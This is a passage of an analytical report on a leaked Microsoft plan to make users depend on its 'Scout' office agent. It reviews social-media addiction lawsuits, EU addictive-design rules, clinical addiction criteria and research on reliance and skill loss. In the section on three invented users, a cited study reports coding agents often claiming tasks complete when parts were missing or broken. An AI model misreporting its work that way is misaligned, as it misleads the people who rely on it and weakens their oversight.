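The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reported that Meta pointed to the plaintiff's difficult home life and that YouTube said she had barely used its service.

The jurors saw internal documents about how the two companies tried to attract younger users. The website RankedBrief, citing NPR's coverage, quotes a Meta document as saying that to "win big with teens" the company "must bring them in as tweens". It also describes an internal memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The line about tweens is as blunt as "Make people addicted", but the memo was probably more damaging because it suggested that Meta had data on children below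 Instagram's minimum age of 13.

The jury found against both companies on 25 March. The Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows exactly what it decided about Meta. The form asks seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

- Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
- Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
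- Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
- Was the failure to do so a substantial factor in the harm?

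None of these seven questions was about whether Meta meant to addict anyone, so a juror who believed that Meta had never wanted to hurt a child could still have answered yes to all of them. Some news reports blurred this. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), for example, wrote in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jury had decided the companies "designed their platforms to hook young users". The plaintiff's lawyers argued that, but the jury did not have to decide it.

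The jury came closer to the question of intent when it found that both companies had acted with malice, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal reported. But in California, malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety as well as intent to injure them. To win punitive damages (money meant to punish) from a company for malice, a plaintiff must also connect the malice to an officer, director or "managing agent" of the company. A memo from someone senior can therefore matter much more than the same memo from an engineer. A corporate vice president who runs a product might qualify as a managing agent.

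The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million for the harm, with Meta responsible for 70%, and the total reached $6 million, according to the legal news service MLex. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. By mid-July both companies were appealing, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

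A federal case that a coalition of states brought against Meta in Oakland involved much more money. According to California Courts Newsroom's *Meta Endorses $17B Deal to End Child Safety Suit Against Instagram, Facebook* (2026), the states claimed that Meta had designed addictive features, knew they exposed young users to mental harm and intentionally misled the public about the risk. Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) puts the firm commitment at $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. Many headlines give a figure of $18 billion because Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

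Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) notes, so the settlement does not establish what the documents proved. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the American privacy organization EPIC, reports that thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue.

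New Mexico had sued Meta on its own, and in March a jury there found that Meta had broken state law in a case about misleading users over safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. According to Fortune (2026), the penalties had reached about $942 million by August.

### What the ClawPilot plan could prove

Nobody has reported being harmed by Scout, so a claim like K.G.M.'s against Microsoft would currently have no plaintiff. The published passages also contain nothing like Meta's research on its users. They mention high retention and intensive use, but give no sign that anyone at Microsoft had looked for harm, let alone found it and continued anyway.

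If harm appeared later, the plan would help a plaintiff. Microsoft could hardly argue that nobody foresaw people becoming dependent on the agent, because the team wrote that this would happen and was already happening. The plaintiff would still have to show that the dependence was dangerous and not merely convenient.

The plan could also matter in a case about deception. The states accused Meta of making public statements about its products that contradicted what it knew. A lawyer would certainly contrast Microsoft's June denial that it was encouraging dependency with the plan's phrase "depend on it daily", but would also have to show that the denial had misled customers about something they cared about. This use of the plan seems more promising than trying to prove that Microsoft intended to addict people, though still unlikely to succeed.

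### EU rules on addictive design

European regulators also have little need to prove intent. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and a company can break these rules without wanting to harm anybody.

The main test so far is TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke it. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the Commission thought rewarding users with endless new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission added preliminary findings about minors in July and about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending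 similar and sometimes harmful videos, on 6 November. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reported that regulators wanted TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose what to recommend. TikTok can still respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

In the autumn the Commission proposed two more laws, the KIDS Act in September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the provisions that create legal duties. The KIDS Act concerns children, while the Digital Fairness Act also covers adults and would replace the EU's general law on unfair treatment of consumers.

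Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app daily) and "certain AI interactions". Companies would mostly have to let people switch such features off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes the duty as covering both features designed to encourage compulsive use and those that could be "reasonably foreseen" to do so. Under that wording, a plan headed "Make people addicted" would help a regulator's case but would not be necessary to it.

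The proposal has critics on both sides. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Users would have to find the setting to turn them off themselves, and Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of the cookie banner.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, rejects the whole category, arguing that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. It says that if "excessive" use makes a product addictive, the label could apply to books and television. The objection has some force against the word "excessive", which needs a standard for how much use is too much. It is less convincing against an off switch, because a person can reasonably want to turn off autoplay without having a disorder.

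Neither proposal is law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Whether these rules reach Scout

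These rules probably do not apply to Scout as Microsoft offered it in June. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act would cover what businesses do to consumers. Scout's customers are organizations, and an accountant who uses it at work is not a consumer in that sense. The risk duties in the Digital Services Act apply to very large platforms such as TikTok, and the KIDS Act is about children.

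The proposal would give employees no right to an off switch, though they arguably need one more than consumers do. A consumer who feels too attached to an app can delete it, but an employee may have to use whatever the employer has bought.

A household version of Scout is plausible, since Shahine's original Lobster sent reminders to his family. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to that version, including its rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf. Article 17 might apply too, depending on which "AI interactions" it finally covers. Microsoft could probably comply easily, because Scout was already off by default in June.

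The EU's AI Act, which is not limited to consumers, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The published parts of the plan describe no such technique, and getting people to rely on an agent by making it good at filing expenses would not count as manipulation.

The coverage of the leak mentions no investigation, lawsuit or bill about Scout. This is not surprising for an experimental product that few people outside Microsoft could use in June, and it does not mean that any authority has examined the plan and found it acceptable.

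### The OECD entry

The closest thing to an official record of the affair is an entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that collects data and advises governments. The entry, titled *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns*, states that Microsoft "intentionally designed" Scout to make users addicted. It is a summary of press reports, marked on the page as "AI generated", rather than an official finding of intent. A disclaimer says that the monitor's information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

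The summary also goes further than the evidence. It says Microsoft meant to addict users by integrating Scout deeply into Microsoft 365, but the published part of phase one concerns the standalone app. It lists consumers as the people affected and customer service as the business function, although Scout is an office tool for employees. The monitor classified the case more carefully than it titled it, recording a "hazard" (something that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an "incident", because the coverage contained no evidence that Scout had harmed anyone.

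## Addiction: the clinical meaning and whether a work agent can meet it

Neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals lists AI addiction. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, includes two addictions that don't involve drugs, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Gaming disorder is the closer model for compulsive use of software. If the heading "Make people addicted" is meant literally, Scout would have to affect office workers roughly the way video games affect the minority of players who have this disorder.

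### How clinicians define it

The definition of gaming disorder has four parts:

- Impaired control: the person cannot reliably decide when to start playing, how long to play or when to stop.
- Growing priority: gaming comes before other interests and daily activities.
- Continuation despite harm: the person carries on, or plays more, after gaming has caused problems.
- Serious impairment: the pattern causes marked distress or does significant damage to family life, work, study or another important area.

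All four must be present, normally for at least 12 months, although a clinician can diagnose a severe case sooner. The number of hours played is not a criterion, so a professional player may practise for ten hours a day without having the disorder. A student who plays for four hours a day may well have it if they have tried to stop and are failing a degree because of their gaming.

The 12-month requirement alone rules out nearly every Scout user so far. The internal pilot began in March 2026, so only an unusually severe case could qualify before March 2027.

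Many researchers use an older and looser model. In 2005 the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that addictions to drugs and to activities share six components. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood (mood modification). They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It causes conflict with other people or with the rest of their life, and they return to it after stopping (relapse). Tolerance and withdrawal come from the study of drugs, and neither is a criterion for gaming disorder.

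Critics object that such checklists treat enthusiasm as illness. A keen cyclist may think about riding all day, ride to cheer up, need longer and longer routes, become irritable when an injury prevents riding, argue at home about lost weekends and fail at every attempt to cut back. The cyclist then meets all six components, but few people would think they needed psychiatric treatment.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) make this objection about chatbots in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for drug addiction. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment (trouble managing normal life), and that existing research did not provide it. They feared that a careless diagnosis would lead to unnecessary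 treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

A year later there were more studies, but the evidence was not much stronger. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) reviewed 48 publications and found that most of the research consisted of one-time surveys and that the line between high engagement and addiction was still unclear. Vasiliu shares the worry about treating ordinary habits as illness, but also tells clinicians to watch for patients who are distressed, have lost control or can no longer function normally.

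### Chatbots and companionship

Most of this research is about conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied the chatbot's mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the topic of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice), and measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

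Neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had, but this is only a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. The trial cannot show whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use and every group had a chatbot. Some reviews still repeat a more dramatic result that does not appear in the study's revised summary. Vasiliu, for example, writes that voice conversations at first seemed to reduce loneliness and that the benefit then faded.

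A second trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did include a group without a chatbot. Some participants chatted with a companion bot every day for three weeks while others played word games. Overall, the chatbot did not significantly affect its users' social lives.

Microsoft also studied the subject in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Researchers encouraged 89 people to use Copilot or one of three rival chatbots for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to the AI increased over five weeks, but attachment is not addiction, because a person can be fond of a chatbot and still control how much they use it.

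The most worrying evidence comes from individual cases. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses accounts by people who felt addicted to roleplay, to a chatbot companion or to asking endless questions. Some put the chatbot ahead of essential everyday tasks and had tried and failed to quit, which comes close to the criteria of growing priority and impaired control. One wrote, "The only thing that gets me excited now is the AI chats." Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old patient who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol, until his sleep and work suffered. These cases show that compulsive chatbot use can be serious, but they don't show how common it is.

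These findings only partly apply to Scout. People who roleplay with a chatbot enjoy the conversation itself, and the chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees. Somebody who asks Scout to find a meeting time wants the meeting arranged with as little conversation as possible. Scout runs on a language model, though, so an isolated employee could start confiding in it. The research on companion chatbots would then apply to those conversations, but not to Scout's work managing a calendar.

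### What the scales fail to separate

Surveys often find high rates of AI addiction, but the rates depend on what the questionnaires count. Vasiliu cites one survey in which 33% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns, and another in which AI dependence among Chinese adolescents rose from 17% to 24% in a semester.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies, more than half of them on college or university students. They found that many scales combine compulsion, emotional attachment and ordinary reliance in a single score. One study, for example, used all three of these statements:

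- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"

Only the first is about control. The second describes attachment, and a satisfied user with no problem could agree with the third. Two people could therefore get the same score for different reasons.

Other scales have similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which combines trust in the chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so a score cannot show who has a disorder. *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* gives "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" as a sample item from the Generative AI Dependency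 Scale. Agreeing raises a person's score, though the statement is true of anyone who takes an AI's advice. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* quotes another item from the scale, about getting "frustrated or irritable" when AI is unavailable, which many office workers would also say about email.

That scale leaves out tolerance, according to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*. The omission makes sense for a work tool, because someone who gives an agent more jobs each month may just have found more jobs it does well.

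Some newer scales do measure the important features of addiction. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale with separate parts for loss of control and negative effects. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) tested 919 students with a scale that includes functional impairment. These scales are useful if researchers report the parts separately. If they report only a total, an enthusiastic user who has suffered no harm can still score high.

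*Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that AI addiction is an overlooked risk, describes a study of the companion app Replika that measured addiction with seven items borrowed from a scale for fast-food addiction. The study linked qualities such as the chatbot's warmth and constant availability to higher addiction scores but found no significant effect on well-being. Either the study missed the harm or many people with high scores were doing fine.

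### Programmers who cannot stop

Research on students and chatbots is weak evidence about agents that do office work. Programmers who use coding agents are a better comparison, since they also hand over tasks, wait for results and check them.

Several developers have described something that sounds like addiction. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, who went without sleep after getting "hooked on Claude" and spent two months prompting it excessively, often to build tools that went unused. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, compared coding with agents to playing a slot machine and reported months of disturbed sleep, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編程工具恐成癮* (2026). In LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, said that nobody had demanded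 his late hours, but "I can't get myself to get up from the computer."

The pleasure of making things seems to keep them there. Eisele (2026), in *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents*, calls the excitement of discovering that an idea has become possible the "creation high". Eisele also describes struggling to close the laptop because there is always something else to build. Jiralerspong (2026), in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, jokes about having become a "slopaholic".

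Coddy Tech, a company that teaches programming, surveyed 305 developers for *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026). It found that 43% had kept coding with AI after hours when they had meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep to continue. The company classed 41% as "Hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use, such as losing track of time or promising themselves just one more iteration.

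Continuing after meaning to stop is some evidence of impaired control, but most people have also done this while reading a novel. Only 25% of the developers wished they could cut back, and 61% thought the rewards outweighed the toll. 商傳媒 made the survey sound worse by reporting that 80% considered their use of AI to have reached the level of dependence. Spektor's figure includes everyone who had felt that way at least once.

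Data on working hours don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves, but they don't show whether people work longer because they are addicted to an agent or because they fear being laid off. The analytics company Multitudes followed more than 500 developers and found that those using AI submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours. Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, said in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* that pressure to produce more seemed to be part of the reason. Half of the developers in the Coddy Tech survey also said their employer now expected more output because of AI.

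Employees can also come to use AI more without pressure from above. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed an American technology company that did not require its staff to use AI. Employees still began prompting it during lunch and breaks, and, according to LeadDev, just before leaving their desks so that their agents could work while they were away. Some found their breaks less refreshing as a result. Scout could plausibly take up more of its users' day in the same way.

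Even so, Scout offers much less of the excitement that programmers describe, because an accountant has only so many expenses to file, while a programmer can always think of another app to build. Email is the most likely exception, since it keeps arriving and many people already check it compulsively. An anxious user can also keep checking the log of Scout's regular heartbeat runs.

### Three invented users

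Three hypothetical employees use Scout. A clerk opens it forty times a day and goes home early. A manager checks its work through the night and sleeps badly. The third never opens Scout, which runs set tasks in the background, but cannot work when it is down.

| Criterion | Clerk | Manager | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | No | Yes, if attempts to stop have failed | No |
| Growing priority | No | Probably, since checking displaces sleep | No |
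| Continuation despite harm | No | Yes, if the manager knows the cause | No |
| Serious impairment | No | Possibly, depending on how bad the days become | Only when Scout is down |

The clerk opens Scout about every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day and would probably look the most addicted of the three on a usage chart. But the clerk meets none of the criteria, because the work gets done and the evenings are free. That would change if the clerk began staying late to improve agent skills that already worked, and could not stop.

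Only the manager might be addicted, but the manager could also have good reasons to check the agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, 41% of developers had often seen an agent report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Half of the 203 respondents found that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. Checking an agent's work is therefore sensible, though it can usually wait until morning.

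Scout's settings could help show whether a manager's checking is prudent or compulsive. By default, Scout sends no email unattended, so a manager who has kept the defaults has little to fear overnight. If that manager has also turned off night runs but still gets up at three to check the log, that suggests impaired control. A manager who lets Scout send email unattended has a real reason to worry, but can remove it by changing the setting. If the boss expects someone to watch the agent all night, the problem is the job's demands rather than the manager's self-control.

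Even compulsive checking might not be an addiction to Scout. *Brainrot* quotes a definition by the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman in which an addictive behaviour can produce pleasure as well as relieve discomfort. The manager may get only relief, as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do when they recheck a lock. A clinician would ask whether the manager checked other things this way before using Scout.

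The employee who cannot work without Scout meets none of the first three criteria. The impairment is real, but the tool's absence causes it, not its use. This is dependence, which is not necessarily a mild form of addiction. Vasiliu places dependence between problematic use and addiction on a pyramid of severity, but also says that a dependent person may have no clear impairment and may not have lost control. A bookkeeper can depend completely on a spreadsheet without being ill.

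### What would show that Scout is addictive

Clinical addiction to Scout is possible but unlikely to be common. Its tasks are mostly chores, and a user gains little by spending longer on them. Compulsive checking is the most plausible route, particularly for people who are already anxious or who cannot stop checking their email. The programmers' accounts of losing sleep over coding tools are a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, since many people would once have thought that absurd. But nobody has reported a case involving Scout, and there is no published clinical study of people who use office agents.

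A good study would follow Scout users for at least a year and compare them with colleagues who had similar jobs but no access. If an employer introduced Scout department by department in random order, researchers could test whether sleep and evening work changed when it arrived. They would need to record workload and managers' expectations, and have clinicians interview the heaviest users instead of relying on a questionnaire score.

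The most telling evidence would come from users who wanted to stop. An employer could offer to switch off Scout outside working hours for anyone who asked. If people repeatedly asked for this, turned Scout back on at night and kept doing so as their health or work got worse, they would show impaired control and continued use despite harm. Microsoft could learn from its records how often people use Scout late at night, but not whether they had been trying to sleep.

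## Dependence: how people come to rely on an agent that acts for them

An employee who never opens Scout but cannot work when it is down depends on it without being addicted. This dependence may be harmless, since offices also stop when the electricity fails and few people think staff should learn to work without power. But the employee may also have been passing on Scout's mistakes for months, or may have forgotten how to do the job.

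### Three kinds of dependence

Useful reliance means a tool does a job well and people plan their work around it. Losing the tool is inconvenient or expensive, but relying on it causes no problems while it works.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing definition of overreliance, "users accepting incorrect recommendations". By this definition, a worker who forwards a summary with the wrong deadline is overreliant, but one who sends out a dull but accurate summary without thinking is not.

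Skill loss means that people get worse at a task after handing it over. New employees may never learn the task in the first place.

An accountant who lets Scout file expenses, but checks the totals and could still file them by hand, shows useful reliance. Approving a €40 dinner that Scout entered as €400 would be overreliance. If the accountant can no longer use the expense system a year later, that is skill loss, even if Scout has never made a mistake. Skill loss can also lead to overreliance, because someone who has forgotten the rules is less likely to spot a claim that breaks them.

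*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a person and an AI system perform better together while the person gets worse at doing the task alone. An employer who counts only finished work would not notice that decline. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Working alone afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

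### How Scout could make people rely on it

Microsoft documents the features described here, but the claims about their effects on users are inferences. Nobody appears to have published a study of how people's work changes after they start using Scout.

According to Microsoft's user guide, Scout saves information it classes as important, even if the user has not asked it to. Users can also search their old sessions with questions such as "What did I work on last week?" People probably come to rely on this memory because it is useful. An accountant, for example, has to explain in the first week who approves travel and which version of the budget report the director likes. After some months a one-line request is enough, while a colleague or a rival program would still need the full explanation.

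*VisionClaw* (2026) describes something similar. Four researchers wore smart glasses connected to OpenClaw during February and March 2026 and recorded 555 spoken requests. At first they mostly asked about things like the weather, the news and products. Once they had set up agent skills and the system had stored more about them, they asked for briefings that combined their calendar, email and lab notes. The agent became more useful as they used it, which encouraged them to use it more. But these were four people testing their own system, and they didn't measure how well they managed without it.

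Scout's memory may also favour whatever people do most often. Werner told Microsoft's Command Line site that he had designed a memory in which repeatedly used information "is going to stick" and unused information gradually fades. The user guide says only that memories persist and that users can view and delete them, so it is unclear how much of this design customers received. If Scout works as Werner described, it should become especially good at weekly routines. But it could lose a rule that matters once a year, such as the auditors' need for a paper copy, which the accountant might also have forgotten by then.

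Stored facts can also go out of date. Shahine once gave ChatGPT his children's ages and found a year later that it still had them as 17 and 13. In an office, an agent might similarly keep sending invoices to a manager who has changed jobs. A user who trusts the agent's memory may not notice the mistake, and is then relying on the agent too much.

Users can hand Scout a whole routine by writing instructions in a text file, called an agent skill. Microsoft gives the example of a weekly status report, for which Scout goes through the user's sent emails, calendar and completed tasks and writes a summary organized by project. Each skill leaves the user one less job to do by hand, which fits the leaked plan's expectation of daily dependence. Skills can also reduce dependence, because colleagues can read the files, which may contain procedures that nobody had written down before.

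Judgement is harder to write down, because people may know how to do something without being able to state everything it involves, a point that Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They gave 61 professionals simulated cases, such as an employee's confidential complaint about a manager. A language model turned each participant's decisions, written reasoning and chats with simulated colleagues into a draft agent skill. Participants were less willing to let AI systems reuse this material than to let human professionals reuse it. Those who agreed to AI reuse shared their conversations less often than their finished work or their reasoning. An agent skill may therefore lack things its author didn't want to share as well as things the author couldn't put into words. The cases were invented, though, and the experiment measured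 willingness to share rather than reliance.

With a heartbeat or an automation, the user may see only the result, not the rules behind it. For instance, in an ordinary conversation Scout asks about tentative appointments before offering those times to other people, but during a heartbeat run it treats those times as busy. An accountant who doesn't know this could lose a slot for an important meeting to an appointment that nobody confirmed.

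In the final step, the person stops following the details. Scout shows its steps as it works, but this display, like the approval requests and the heartbeat log, helps only if the user reads it. The app also lets users follow its work less closely, by choosing "Always allow" or by skipping Scout's questions and letting it continue with the information it has. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that delegation can grow out of convenience and habit until people no longer check the intermediate steps, though it reports no experiment testing this.

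### Do people accept wrong work?

The best experimental evidence on checking an agent's work comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants left the mistake unresolved in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

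Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of office work, an accountant will check Scout's work better for knowing the expense rules, but not for having used Scout for a year.

A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When the hidden mistake came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11, but these are too few cases to show how quickly people relax. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first-round results, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

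The participants were 19 to 35 years old and worked in a laboratory on code that nobody was going to use. They might have been more careful with their own employer's money. But office work rarely has automatic checks, and if Scout leaves an important email out of a summary, the summary can still look complete.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks from their office work. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether the AI had changed how much effort the thinking took. All of the data were self-reported. Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research and the other at Carnegie Mellon University.

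Participants in Lee and colleagues' survey said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also described a shift from doing the work to checking it and fitting it together. The survey did not test participants' skills or count the AI errors they accepted, and it cannot show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. Nearly all the participants used ChatGPT, which shows its answer to the person who asked, whereas an agent that works in the background may not.

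There is less research on agents that run errands. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarizes a study in which 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected performance, how much people trusted the agent, and how well that trust matched its reliability. The summary includes no findings on whether people became less able to do the tasks themselves.

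### Do people lose the skill?

The most worrying study of experienced workers is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some procedures without AI, so the researchers compared their unaided work in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these unaided procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

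The fall was statistically significant, but Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

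Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. A sudden Scout outage would be more like the Polish situation, since the user would have had no time to readjust.

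In an Anthropic study, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed a task using a programming library they didn't know, either with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

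Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who let it write all the code averaged 39%, and seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The trial also tested learning over only about an hour, so it can't show whether an experienced accountant forgets familiar work over a year.

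Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with a total of 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but made later unaided work worse, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The overview also cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to AI raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants, and most of the gain remained after a week. Participants who had asked for explanations gained the most. Scout's usual tasks are closer to asking for solutions, because a person who tells it to file expenses wants the task done rather than explained.

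Office workers can still learn from AI on the job. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer support agents, found that an assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. When the software unexpectedly failed, the workers were still more productive than before they had it. This is good evidence against the idea that AI always weakens skills. But these workers saw every suggestion and decided whether to use it, so they had many chances to learn from good examples. An accountant has far fewer such chances when Scout files their expenses in the background.

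### A week without Scout

Suppose an accountant has used Scout for a year to sort email, file expenses, chase late invoices and prepare the Monday budget meeting. Then the company finds a security problem, and its administrator blocks Scout for a week. A short loss of connection would matter much less, because Scout pauses its work and resumes when the connection returns, according to Microsoft's FAQ.

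What the accountant recovers at once:

- Emails, calendar entries and contacts, which are in Outlook.
- Finished reports and spreadsheets, which Scout saves in an ordinary folder.
- The written instructions in any custom agent skills stored on the computer, which open in a text editor.
- Simple tasks such as answering an email or inviting three people to a meeting.

What the accountant has to relearn:

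- How to use the expense system and which code goes with which kind of cost.
- The order of the steps in the budget report, if the agent skill describes them only briefly.
- Which invoices are late, who has already had a reminder and what they replied.
- How to tell quickly which of 80 new emails matter.

What nobody else knows:

- Preferences and exceptions that exist only in Scout's memory, which the accountant normally opens through the app's settings.
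- Why the accountant once told Scout not to chase a particular client in August.
- Which actions the accountant has set to "Always allow", and what Scout has been doing under those permissions.

Most of this is annoying rather than serious. By Wednesday the accountant would probably be filing expenses again, though slowly, since relearning a task is usually easier than learning it. A colleague who joined after Scout arrived would have a harder week, because they may never have filed a claim by hand.

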